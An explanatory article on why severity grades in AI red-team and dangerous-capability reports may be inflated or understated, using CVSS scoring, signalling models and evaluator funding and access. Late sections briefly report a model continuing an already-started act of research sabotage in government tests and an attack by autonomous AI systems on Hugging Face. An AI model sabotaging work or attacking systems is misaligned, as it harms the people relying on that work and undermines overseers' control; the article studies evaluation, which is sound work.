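# Incentives to Inflate Severity in AI Red-Team and Dangerous Capability Reports

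## What severity means and who reports it

People who test AI systems for danger, like people who search software for security flaws, usually grade each finding by severity, which is how bad the consequences would be if someone exploited it. In Anthropic's *ANT-2026-DJBBBBPE · temporalio/temporal* (2026), an entry in the AI developer's public ledger of flaws, the model Claude Mythos Preview graded a weakness in Temporal Server, a program for running long multi-step jobs, as Critical. Temporal, the company that maintains the program, scored the same weakness 2.3 out of 10, or Low, in the public record that OSV's *CVE-2026-5199* (2026) reproduces.

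Software teams use severity grades to decide what to fix first, and AI developers use them to decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. Outsiders can seldom repeat the tests, so they mostly have to trust the grade. Yet the person who assigns it often has a fee, a reputation or continued access to a developer's models at stake, or fears having missed something terrible. These pressures could push grades up or down, and not necessarily in the same direction for everyone. Severity inflation is a systematic tendency, whether intended or not, to grade findings higher than well-informed later judgement or later events support.

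### Severity, exploitability, likelihood and risk

Severity concerns only consequences. Exploitability is how feasible it is for a real attacker to use the flaw or capability under real conditions. Likelihood is the probability that someone does so over some period, which depends on feasibility, motives and easier alternatives. Risk combines consequences and likelihood. The software company Red Hat defines it as the potential for loss or damage if a threat exploits a vulnerability.

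A finding can be real and severe but still hard to exploit. One example is a flaw in Temporal servers, which several teams or customers can share, each in its own isolated area. The flaw let a user in one area reset or delete jobs in another, which could seriously harm a business whose orders run through those jobs. But the attacker needed an account with write access on the same cluster, which most would-be attackers lack, and had to know or guess the job's identifier. The operator also had to have configured the servers to give internal components authority across all areas.

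(Exploitability doesn't explain the whole gap between the two grades. Temporal graded the damage itself as limited too. It also published its score on 1 April 2026, five weeks before Anthropic sent its report, so the Low was not a reply to Claude's Critical.)

The same distinction applies to findings about AI. A chatbot may correctly explain one step in making a pathogen to someone who has no laboratory. A tester who reports only that the explanation was correct tells the reader something about severity but almost nothing about risk. When testers attach probabilities to their claims, readers can check their calibration, which is how well their stated confidence matches the results. For example, about 70% of the claims a tester makes with 70% confidence should hold.

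### How software flaws get their scores

Software security has had decades to develop ways of grading severity, and much of the best evidence on inflated severity comes from that field. The first step is to identify each vulnerability. The CVE Program's *Terminology* defines a CVE ID as a unique identifier for one specific vulnerability, so people can be sure they are discussing the same one. Abdullahi reports in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (2026) that the year's count had reached 100,000 by mid-November.

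CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign the identifiers and publish the records. Many are software makers covering their own products, but the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) also lists open-source maintainers, vulnerability researchers, national response teams and companies that run bug bounties. A maintainer is whoever is responsible for a piece of software and decides whether and how to fix a reported flaw. The CNA whose remit best covers the software, often its maker, gets the first chance to assign an identifier. Temporal is the CNA for its own software, so the official record shows Temporal's score rather than Claude's.

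The score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), owned by FIRST, a US non-profit. The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document* lists eight base properties of a flaw for a rater to assess.

| Base property | What the rater decides | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | How close the attacker has to get | Network, adjacent, local, physical |
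| Attack complexity | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low, high |
| Privileges required | What access the attacker must already hold | None, low, high |
| User interaction | Whether some other person has to do something first | None, required |
| Scope | Whether the damage crosses the component's own security boundary | Unchanged, changed |
| Confidentiality | How much restricted information leaks | None, low, high |
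| Integrity | How far the attacker can alter data | None, low, high |
| Availability | How far the attacker can put the component out of action | None, low, high |

A fixed formula turns the eight answers into a number. Zero is rated None, 0.1 to 3.9 Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 to 10.0 Critical.

The first four properties measure ease of attack, so what the industry calls a severity score combines severity with exploitability. FIRST tells raters to assume the reasonable worst case across different installations, and an attacker who has already found the flaw and knows the target's weaknesses well. If the attack works only in a particular configuration, the rater assumes the target is in it. FIRST's *User Guide* (2019) adds that the configuration must be a reasonable one. These assumptions raise the score by design. FIRST offers further properties to correct for this,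 such as whether working attack code exists and what defences a given user has, but publishers typically give only the base score. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* accordingly states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk."

Applying the formula still requires judgement. The FIRST guide gives two examples of flaws that reveal an administrator's password. In the first, a stranger on the internet obtains it from a web server. The rater should count only the leak, for a score of 7.5, because nobody has shown that the stranger can reach a login prompt. In the second, the attacker already has an ordinary account on the machine and can log in again as administrator, so the rater counts full loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, for a score of 7.8. A rater who also counted what the stranger might do with the password in the first case would inflate the score without misreporting any technical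 facts.

Temporal's score of 2.3 comes from a newer version, CVSS 4.0, released on 1 November 2023 according to NVD. This version adds a property for special conditions that an attack needs, and it replaces scope with separate grades for damage to the vulnerable system and to other systems. The bands keep their names, but scores from the two versions are not strictly comparable.

For years, analysts at the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the standards agency NIST runs, scored every submitted CVE themselves, even when the CNA had already scored it. NIST (2026) stopped doing this routinely in April, after submissions grew 263% between 2020 and 2025. It will still add its own score if a user asks for one, but for many new flaws the only official score now comes from the CNA.

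### Terms for testing AI systems

AI testing developed without common identifiers or a common score, and even its central term, "red team", is loosely defined. A red team is a group of people, inside or outside a developer, who deliberately attack or misuse a system to find out what can go wrong. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, traces the phrase from military war games to computer security, where red teams try to break into a specific network, and then to AI, where they mostly try to get a model to produce outputs its developer has ruled out. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) quote the 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, which defined the practice as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". They point out that this doesn't specify which flaws matter, who should look for them or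 how to report the results.

CSET notes that a red team can prove that a weakness exists but not that there are none. This limit applies however people define severity. Because of it, red-team reports consist mostly of bad news, and a long list of findings may result from a thorough team as easily as from a dangerous model.

Red teams typically produce jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause grave harm, such as building a biological weapon. Testers may switch off the safeguards for this. People often use the two labels interchangeably, which makes severity harder to judge, because a jailbreak may unlock nothing of value to an attacker, and a model with a dangerous capability may be very hard to jailbreak.

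The developer usually announces the results in a system card, the report it publishes with a model to describe the model's tests and risks. Many developers also set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they promise stronger safeguards or a halt. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 review of these commitments, quotes one threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it by giving "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)" that would let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy such a weapon. The review marks the framework down because the developer never defines "material". Two honest testers could therefore disagree about whether the same results show that a model has reached the threshold.

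Uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task with an AI model than with the other means available, such as a search engine. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose to measure it as a ratio:

U = (performance of people with the model) ÷ (performance of people without it)

A value of 1 means that the model adds nothing, and 5 means that people do five times as well with it. The ratio doesn't show the starting success rate, so a rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 20% to 100% both give 5. It becomes infinite when nobody in the comparison group succeeds, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign of a wholly new capability that deserves the highest scrutiny. That sign can be misleading in small trials. If one unaided novice in ten could do the task, a comparison group of ten novices would still contain no successes about 35% of the time, and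 the model would then seem to have made possible something that novices could already do, though rarely.

Most red-team reports don't calculate a ratio. Vaccaro and colleagues observe that the exercises tend to end as soon as harmful content appears, and the reports rarely include a baseline for what a motivated person could do with ordinary tools. The severity grade then depends on how alarming the text looks to the person reading it.

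### Who reports on AI systems

Five kinds of reporter produce most of the findings:

- A developer's own red team works with the closest access to the model, and its results feed the system card.
- Contracted testers are outside specialists whom the developer engages, often before release, and who depend on it for access.
- Government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, test models on behalf of the state.
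- Independent researchers, at universities, non-profits and security firms, choose their own targets and publish under their own names.
- Bounty hunters look for flaws in return for a reward, which commonly rises with severity.

These describe who is responsible for the report, but others may do the work. Feffer and colleagues found red teams made up of handpicked experts, of paid crowdworkers or members of the public at live events, and of language models that attack other models or themselves. In the Temporal case, an AI model found the flaw and rated its severity from the source code alone. Anthropic's security staff then triaged the finding, and the report went out with a note that nobody had yet reproduced the attack on running software.

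### Four explanations for a grade that doesn't hold

If a finding is reported as Critical and a later reviewer rates it Low, there could be four quite different explanations. The sections below examine which of them the evidence supports.

The reporter may have exaggerated deliberately, choosing a higher grade than they privately believed was right. A private assessment that contradicts the published one would establish this, but overturned grades can't, however many there are, because they don't show what the reporter believed. Grades that rise whenever the reward for a high grade rises would suggest deliberate exaggeration, though people can drift towards the rewarded answer without noticing.

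An honest but cautious assessor can give the same number as an insincere one. When a software maker announces a flaw but withholds the details, NVD analysts assume the worst case, and a flaw with no published details gets 10.0. Vaccaro and colleagues want uplift studies to lean the same way because they consider overlooking a dangerous model worse than raising a false alarm. If a miss is twenty times as bad as a false alarm, a tester should raise the alarm at a probability of about 5%, and around nineteen in twenty of those borderline alarms will be false. This practice still counts as severity inflation if readers mistake the worst case for a best estimate, but readers who know the rule can allow for it fairly easily.

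Competent people also grade the same facts differently. Vaccaro and colleagues cite a Nuclear Threat Initiative report in which biosecurity experts varied widely on how much danger AI adds. With random error of this kind, a second rater should raise about as many grades as they lower, except at the top of the scale, where a grade can only stay the same or fall. Temporal, for example, could only agree with Claude's Critical or lower it. A reviewer who re-grades only Criticals will therefore see what looks like inflation even if the first rater had no bias, so a fair test has to re-grade Lows as well.

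Finally, reports can mislead even when every severity grade is accurate, because readers see the most striking findings. This selection can begin during testing. Feffer and colleagues describe testers who, short of time, kept returning to whichever kind of harm was easiest to trigger. Selection can also occur when someone decides which findings to check. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, outside firms reviewed 1,900 of the model's 23,019 candidate flaws and confirmed 90.8% of those reviewed as real. Echo, the software company that compiled the figures, cautioned that the 1,900 were unlikely to be a random sample, so the rate may describe only the best candidates.

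Selection also combines with random error to inflate published grades, even when raters are unbiased. If a laboratory grades a thousand findings and publishes the ten with the highest grades, those ten will include a disproportionate number of overestimates, and careful re-grading will lower their average.

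## Why a reporter might overstate or understate severity

### How sure to be before raising an alarm

Even a tester with no fee or reputation at stake has to decide how sure to be before calling a finding dangerous. Suppose that missing a real danger costs M, that a false alarm costs F, and that correct calls cost nothing. If the finding has a probability p of being dangerous, silence costs p × M on average and an alarm costs (1 − p) × F. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

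p > F ÷ (F + M)

In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derives a more general version for programs that sort cases into two classes, where correct decisions can also carry losses. It can be right to act as if the less likely answer were true, as when a bank refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm (M = 9, F = 1), the threshold is 0.1. The example below compares a tester who applies this threshold to 100 findings with one who flags only findings that are more likely than not to be dangerous.

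| Probability of real danger | Number of findings | Real dangers among them, on average | Flagged at threshold 0.1? | Flagged at threshold 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 60 | 3 | No | No |
| 0.2 | 30 | 6 | Yes | No |
| 0.8 | 10 | 8 | Yes | Yes |

Of 100 findings, the cautious tester flags 40, of which about 14 are real, and misses 3 real ones. The other tester flags 10, of which 8 are real, and misses 9. If a miss counts nine times as much as a false alarm, the cautious tester does better, with a total loss of 53 against 83. But flagging all 100 findings would also give a loss of 83, so a tester can be too cautious even when misses count much more than false alarms.

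Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, uses the same reasoning to explain why panic, pain and coughing so often occur when nothing is wrong. If fleeing uses 100 calories and a lion attack does harm equal to losing 10,000, an animal should flee from any noise with at least a 1% chance of coming from a lion. Nesse concludes that 99% of these flights will be false alarms. That rate applies only to noises right at the 1% threshold, and noises above it are false alarms less often. In the example above, the threshold is 10%, yet 35% of the flags are real.

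This kind of caution is sound if M and F reflect what the reader stands to lose, the reader knows the threshold, and someone can check the flags before doing anything expensive. It misleads a reader who takes "flagged" to mean "probably dangerous", because 26 of the 40 flags are false. It also misleads anyone who compares the two testers' counts and concludes that one tester's model is four times as dangerous as the other's.

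Readers also differ in how many false alarms they can tolerate. *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* argues that people who can accept many false earthquake alerts should get a much lower alert threshold than people who can't. Similarly, a developer deciding whether to run another day of tests can tolerate more false alarms than a government deciding whether to block a release. A probability lets each reader apply their own threshold, which a single word such as "Critical" doesn't. Elkan recommends much the same for software, estimating the probabilities first and weighing the consequences of errors only when making the decision.

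A reporter may also overstate severity by combining several cautious assumptions. The main example in Nichols and Zeckhauser's *The Perils of Prudence* (1986) is the US Environmental Protection Agency, which estimated cancer risks by choosing a high assumption at each step. If an assessor doubles each of five independent factors and then multiplies them, the result is 32 times too high, although no single step looks unreasonable. For one dry-cleaning fluid, analysts who tried two values for each of three factors got estimates that differed by a factor of 35,000. Officials usually saw only the upper bound. Because the exaggeration varied from one risk to another, it could draw money and attention away from worse dangers and leave people less safe. An AI tester could make the same mistake by assuming that the safeguards fail, that the attacker is unusually persistent and that every later step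 in the laboratory goes well, and then reporting only the final grade.

### Losses that only the reporter bears

In practice, M and F also include the consequences for the reporter. Viscusi and Zeckhauser argue in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* (2015) that the US Food and Drug Administration worries too much about approving a harmful drug relative to holding back a useful one, and that its wish to avoid blame makes this worse. A government AI institute could face the same pressure if the public would blame it for clearing a model that later did harm but would hardly notice if it delayed a harmless one.

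In the example, tripling M from 9 to 27 lowers the threshold below 4%, and the tester flags all 100 findings. A contracted tester who expects to lose a client over a false alarm has the opposite incentive. Raising F from 1 to 9, with M still at 9, raises the threshold to 50%, and the tester flags only 10. Both testers have the same evidence, and each may sincerely regard their threshold as good judgement.

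The timing of blame also matters. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) shows that if people examine forecasts only after a catastrophe, always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that this is because nobody evaluates the forecast if the predicted disaster doesn't happen. F is then close to zero, and so is the threshold. Warnings about AI are especially prone to this when they give no date or probability, since no later event can count against them.

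### What a reader can learn from a slanted report

So far the reader has taken the report at face value. Economists have studied what happens when the reader knows that the reporter wants a stronger response. They call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the reader can't verify it.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, built the standard model, in which a sender knows the truth and a receiver reads the sender's message and acts. They looked for equilibria, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour if the other doesn't change. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, works through the simplest case, which translates easily to severity grades.

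Suppose true severity is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 10. The reader wants to respond in proportion to it, while the reporter wants a response half a point stronger. For each of them, a response two points away from the one they want is more than twice as bad as a response one point away. If the reader believed every number, the reporter would add half a point. The reader would learn to subtract it, the reporter would add more, and so on, so the reader couldn't rely on exact numbers. The reader could rely on broad bands if they were wide enough that exaggerating by a band would produce a stronger response than the reporter wants.

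With a half-point slant, the most informative equilibrium has three bands: 0 to 1.3, 1.3 to 4.7, and 4.7 to 10. The reader responds to each band as if severity were at its midpoint, about 0.7, 3.0 or 7.3. A reporter whose finding is on the upper boundary, at about 4.7, would like a response of 5.2. That is equally far from 3.0 and 7.3, so the reporter gains nothing by switching from one band to the other. Each band is wider than the one below it by four times the slant, so the reader loses the most detail at the top of the scale. With a one-point slant, only two bands are left, 0 to 3 and 3 to 10. At 2.5 points or more, the reader learns nothing, an outcome economists call babbling.

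In this model, the reader still judges severity correctly on average, because everyone knows about the slant and allows for it. But the slant makes reports less informative, which also hurts the reporter, who can no longer communicate that a finding is extremely severe.

Lying usually has some downside for a reporter, who may have to fake evidence, risk a penalty or live with a bad conscience. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) models these downsides and finds that almost every reporter still claims more than the truth, which the paper calls language inflation. Readers expect this and discount the claims, so the plain truth makes a case look less serious than it is, and even a reluctant reporter has to inflate. Because the scale has a maximum, the most serious cases are all reported at the top and readers can't tell them apart. Higher lying costs reduce the inflation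 but don't eliminate this clustering.

For some software flaws the cost seems to be very low. Asadoorian (2024), in *Why CVEs Are an Incentives Problem*, describes a day on which 138 CVEs appeared, two of them with scores of 9.8. By this account none was a real vulnerability, and whoever filed them hadn't contacted the software's developers. (Asadoorian works for a security company, and the article is a commentary.)

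Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, has a formula for the discount that a sensible reader applies. Suppose that danger and safety are equally likely beforehand. Honest advisers, a share λ of the total, report what they see and are right with probability γ. The rest always raise the alarm. After an alarm, the probability of danger is

(1 − λ + λγ) ÷ (2 − λ)

If a reader starts with a 50% estimate of danger, honest advisers are right 90% of the time, and dishonest ones always raise an alarm, then an alarm means a 90% chance of danger when all advisers are honest. That falls to 63% when half are honest and 54% when one in five is. Dishonest advisers weaken an alarm more when real dangers are rare. If only 5% of findings were dangerous, an alarm would mean a 32% chance of danger when all advisers were honest and 8% when half were. Reassurance loses no value in any of these cases, because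 only honest advisers offer it.

Proof can make reports of severity credible. *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture notes by Sobel (2007), considers senders who can prove that the true value is at least as high as they claim. The whole truth then comes out, because the reporter with the worst finding proves it and readers assume that anyone without such proof has something milder. That gives the reporter with the next-worst finding a reason to prove that one, and so on down the scale. A working attack on running software is proof of this kind, at least of exploitability. Such proof is much harder to provide for biological weapons, because a full demonstration would be a crime and possibly a catastrophe. Claims about the gravest AI dangers therefore remain closer to cheap talk than claims about ordinary software flaws.

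### Choosing the test

A reporter who never misstates a result can still choose a slanted test. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, imagine a prosecutor who can decide what to investigate but must disclose everything the investigation finds. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The judge would therefore acquit everyone without an investigation and convict 30% of defendants after a perfect one.

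The prosecutor can get at most 60% of defendants convicted, by designing an investigation that implicates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Of 100 defendants, it implicates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An implicated defendant is then as likely to be guilty as innocent, so the judge convicts all 60. The judge has no better response to the results, even knowing why the prosecutor designed the investigation this way.

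A red team that wants to cause alarm could likewise choose a test that dangerous models always fail and many harmless models also fail, then publish every result. A test that checks only whether a model gives correct technical answers, and not whether a search engine gives them too, might work like that. Conversely, a developer whose model can't be released until someone clears it would prefer a test that safe models always pass and many dangerous ones also pass, such as a few hours of half-hearted attacks. If the model will be released unless a test stops it, the developer is better off, in this theoretical model, with no informative test.

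A popular remedy is to make testers publish everything. Wolitzky points out that senders who can commit in advance to how they will disclose information can bring about more outcomes than those limited to cheap talk. Full publication prevents testers from hiding results, but readers also need to know how often a harmless model would fail the test and a dangerous one would pass.

### Protecting a reputation

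Reporters also have to think about whether people will listen to them next time. In Morris's full model, the adviser gives advice twice. An honest adviser shares the reader's aims, but the reader can't rule out that the adviser is biased and always wants alarm. Since biased advisers raise the alarm more often, each alarm damages the adviser's reputation, even when the danger turns out to be real. An honest adviser who wants influence later therefore has a reason to keep quiet about a real danger now. If this concern is strong enough, the reader learns nothing from either alarm or reassurance.

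An AI tester with a reputation for alarmism might understate a finding for this reason. Similarly, a tester whom readers suspect of being too close to a developer would have a reason to overstate one, because a harsh report is the best evidence of independence. *Careerist experts and political incorrectness* (Chen and Ishida, 2015) responds to Morris by identifying circumstances in which unbiased experts deliberately take the unwelcome position to protect their reputations. So a tester who is afraid of seeming alarmist won't necessarily play findings down.

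A reporter who wants to look competent faces different pressures from one who wants to look unbiased. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Professional advice*, study experts who care only about seeming well informed. An evaluator compares the advice with what turns out to be true and revises their opinion of the expert. If everyone already strongly expects danger, an expert whose evidence points towards safety is more likely to look right by reporting danger anyway. If everyone strongly expects safety, an expert with evidence of danger has the same incentive to report safety.

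Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that an expert in their model can convey at most two distinct messages. These show the direction of the evidence but not its strength, so a scale with four severity bands would in effect shrink to "worrying" and "not worrying". When experts report one after another and each hears the earlier reports, opinion eventually becomes so settled that later experts add nothing, and this can happen before the group has reached the truth. Five AI testers who agree after reading one another's work may therefore provide little more evidence than the first one or two did.

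Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, a laboratory study, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani found that people reported more truthfully when the state of the world was more uncertain and when evaluators assumed that reports were honest. Both results fit the theory, but the participants also behaved in two ways that it didn't predict. The theory is also difficult to apply to AI because it assumes that the truth eventually comes out. If a developer adds safeguards after a warning and nothing bad happens, people may never learn whether the warning was right.

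### Why the highest grades fall when someone checks them

A simple model shows how far random error alone can make the highest grades fall on review. Suppose that true severity averages 5 across all findings, with a standard deviation of 1.5. A rater adds random error that averages zero and has the same standard deviation. Assume too that both follow a bell curve, and ignore the ends of the scale. The share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences is then

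1.5² ÷ (1.5² + 1.5²) = 0.5

and the best estimate of a finding's true severity is

5 + 0.5 × (rating − 5)

For a finding rated 9, this gives 7, which is also the average rating that a second, equally good rater will give such findings. On the CVSS scale, that moves them from the bottom of Critical to the bottom of High. Findings rated 1 will rise to an average of 3 when rated again, but few people re-examine those.

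Now suppose the rater does inflate every grade by one point. Findings rated 9 then have an expected true severity of 6.5, so they fall by 2.5 points on review, compared with 2 points without inflation. Anyone who re-rates only the top findings will see a large drop in both cases, and will need to know the size of the random error very precisely to tell them apart.

An unbiased second rater can easily distinguish an unbiased rater from the one-point inflator by regrading a random sample of everything the first rater graded, including Lows and unpublished findings. The average grade won't change if the first rater was unbiased, but it will fall by one point if the first rater was the inflator. A sample of 100 findings is enough, since chance would typically move the average by only about 0.2. Reviewers can sample more Criticals, because they matter more, if they then weight each grade by how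 common it was originally. The second rater must not see the first grade and needs the same evidence and rules, or else a different policy on worst cases will look like bias. Even then, the comparison shows only that one rater grades higher than the other, and someone has to look at outcomes to find out which is right.

Reviewers who start from disasters are misled in the opposite direction. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* explains that extreme events appear to have surprised even a well-calibrated forecaster. A rater who understands the arithmetic above might report 7 whenever a finding looks like a 9. Those reports will hold up well on average, but findings whose true severity is 9 will have been reported as 7 on average, and an inquiry after a disaster will probably call the rater complacent. A rater who reports first impressions instead will avoid that charge but look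 alarmist to anyone who re-examines the top grades.

### Which way each kind of reporter leans

The table applies these ideas to the reporters described earlier and to maintainers, who often grade flaws in their own software. Its predictions about who will overstate or understate severity are inferences from what each party stands to gain, not measurements.

| Reporter | What alarm brings | What reassurance brings | Predicted direction of error |
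|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own red team | Credit for thoroughness, and publicity for a powerful model | An on-time release without expensive safeguards | Reassurance when a release depends on the result, otherwise possibly alarm |
| Contracted testers | Striking findings that attract other clients | Repeat work and continued access | Reassurance, especially with one dominant client |
| Government institutes | Protection from blame, and a case for a larger budget | Good relations with developers and with ministers who want growth | Alarm about grave harms, unless access depends on goodwill |
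| Independent researchers | Attention, citations and CVEs to their name | Credit for debunking, and a name for sobriety | Alarm in first reports, reassurance in rebuttals |
| Bounty hunters | A larger reward | Little, unless the programme penalises overclaiming | Alarm |
| Maintainers grading their own software | Users who install the fix sooner | Less urgent work and less embarrassment | Reassurance |

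Some of these predictions are firmer than others. Bounty hunters seldom gain from a low severity grade. Asadoorian similarly argues that some independent researchers seek recognition by filing large numbers of trivial flaws. Contracted testers, like auditors, are paid by the firm they assess, but a tester with many clients may value a reputation for toughness more than any single contract. The prediction for developers is the weakest, because the same company may want to tell investors that its model is powerful and regulators that it is safe.

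Changing a few assumptions about the size of these gains would reverse several rows. The direction of the bias depends on how much a tester fears blame compared with losing access, which bias readers already suspect, and whether anyone will ever check the claim. The models take these quantities as given. Morris finds the same problem in asking whether a decision maker should judge advisers by their past advice. Doing so restrains biased advisers and helps identify them, but it can also silence honest ones, and Morris concludes that "any effect could dominate, depending on the parameters." Theory can therefore explain an inflated or understated grade after the fact, but it can't determine which is more common among AI testers.

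## Who pays AI evaluators and who controls what they publish

Contracts, announcements and published reports show some of what each AI evaluator stands to gain or lose. They can show that someone had a motive and an opportunity to change a grade, but a reader would need to compare the draft with the published version to show that anyone did, and evaluators and developers rarely release drafts.

### Pay, access and approval

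The public seldom sees the agreements between developers and outside testers. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe them as bespoke contracts and find that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. OpenAI, however, published parts of its agreements in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

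Under the terms in one excerpt, testers may publish research from their work only after OpenAI reviews the text and approves it in writing. They must also keep confidential the terms of the agreement, the work they produce and the outputs of any unreleased OpenAI model. Another excerpt, which seems to come from a different agreement, is looser. Its confidentiality terms lapse after two years, except for trade secrets, and don't cover results in a non-commercial research paper if they come from a publicly available version of the model. A tester under those terms could repeat a test on the released model and publish the results in such a paper without asking OpenAI, though the released version may differ from the one that worried the tester.

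OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and check facts. METR and Apollo Research, which test advanced models, and the security company Irregular have all published reports after such a review. However, the approval clause doesn't limit OpenAI to those two grounds, so the company could use its review to soften a report, whether or not it has ever done so.

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in free use of its models, and some decline. It says that no payment ever depends on the results. This rules out the crudest incentive, but a tester on a flat fee may still hope for another contract. (The experiments in the next section look at whether changing who pays an assessor changes the report.)

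In a survey of AI companies, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades their safety practices, listed other publication terms that developers could offer. Under the most permissive, evaluators can publish what they like once the model is released. Under others, the company reviews the report first and may redact it, promises in advance to reprint an independent report in full, or publishes the report itself after reviewing it. A reader who doesn't know which terms applied can't tell how much the absence of bad results means.

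Access may matter more than money. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* quotes Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, as saying that because companies open their private models voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side." Chan blames the same dependence for short testing windows and limited access. Some testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks, and researchers often have to share a single connection with strict usage limits. A tester with less time will usually find fewer problems, so a developer could get a milder report without editing it, perhaps only because it was in a hurry.

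*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) cites earlier work arguing that researchers who rely on industry infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that could lead to them losing access, even if nobody censors them. The paper also examines twelve African evaluation projects. Teams that designed their own tests but didn't control the computing power, data, funding and model access were at most partially independent. This result follows partly from the paper's definition of independence, which includes being able to keep working without a supplier's consent. The study measured who held power but didn't test whether anyone withheld a finding because of it.

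In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues mainly object that developers largely decide what outsiders assess, who does the testing, who pays, what the public sees and how to interpret the results. A company that only gives an evaluator access can still restrict the report. If it commissions and pays for the work, the evaluator also has a conflict of interest.

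Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships, and that standard terms stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. They also want cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and an urgent search for ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Even the best current audits rely heavily on what the company tells the auditor, and none can yet rule out serious deception by the company.

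Both papers identify conflicts of interest but don't test whether those conflicts changed any findings. Their recommendations would also expand the field their own authors work in. Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo and other organisations that could get more work if auditing grew, and Chowdhury and Kalkar both list affiliations with evaluation organisations. These interests don't make the papers' account of the contracts wrong.

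### How the named evaluators differ

METR, a non-profit, said in 2025 that it relied on donations and took no payment from AI companies for evaluations, though it accepted free access and computing credits. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning text. METR stated at the start of the report that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. Outsiders can't verify this, but METR's reputation would suffer badly if the statement turned out to be false.

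METR takes no fees, but Gyges (2026) still concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not one. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time. These are reasonable grounds for doubting METR's independence, but they don't show whether any bias would lead METR to overstate or understate risks. A tester whose friends work on safety at a developer might come to share their worries as easily as their loyalty to the company.

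The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government department and funded by taxpayers, but it still needs developers to give it access to models before release. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic gave the UK institute an early snapshot of one model. Outside testers of that model sent Anthropic summaries of their initial findings, which the company tried to reproduce and compared with its own. This is a good way to catch mistakes, but it also gives a developer time to dispute a finding before anyone else hears of it.

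UK AISI has published both reassuring and worrying results. It found no case in which a model started to sabotage research unprompted. But when testers gave models an act of sabotage already under way, Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and never for Opus 4.7. An institute that always reported danger, or always tried to please developers, would be unlikely to publish both kinds of result. A milder bias could still affect which results it emphasises.

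EquiStamp, a commercial tester, has more direct reasons to want work from developers. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios about a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. Canal said that to build it responsibly, the company would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. One AI developer dismissed the concern and suggested that its model could find new flaws on the open internet. A company that sells harder tests gains when customers think the existing ones are too easy, but here EquiStamp also urged caution about how to build the new test.

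### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in full by Gyges). The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), he did so after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

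On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations set out what they thought would make such evaluations credible in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked that evaluators have full editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest, do no other significant business with AI developers, and accept no reward that depends on their findings. They also wanted companies to let evaluators say where they disagreed with one another and with the company's employees. This could be especially valuable for severity grades, because readers would see the disputed grades as well as the final one.

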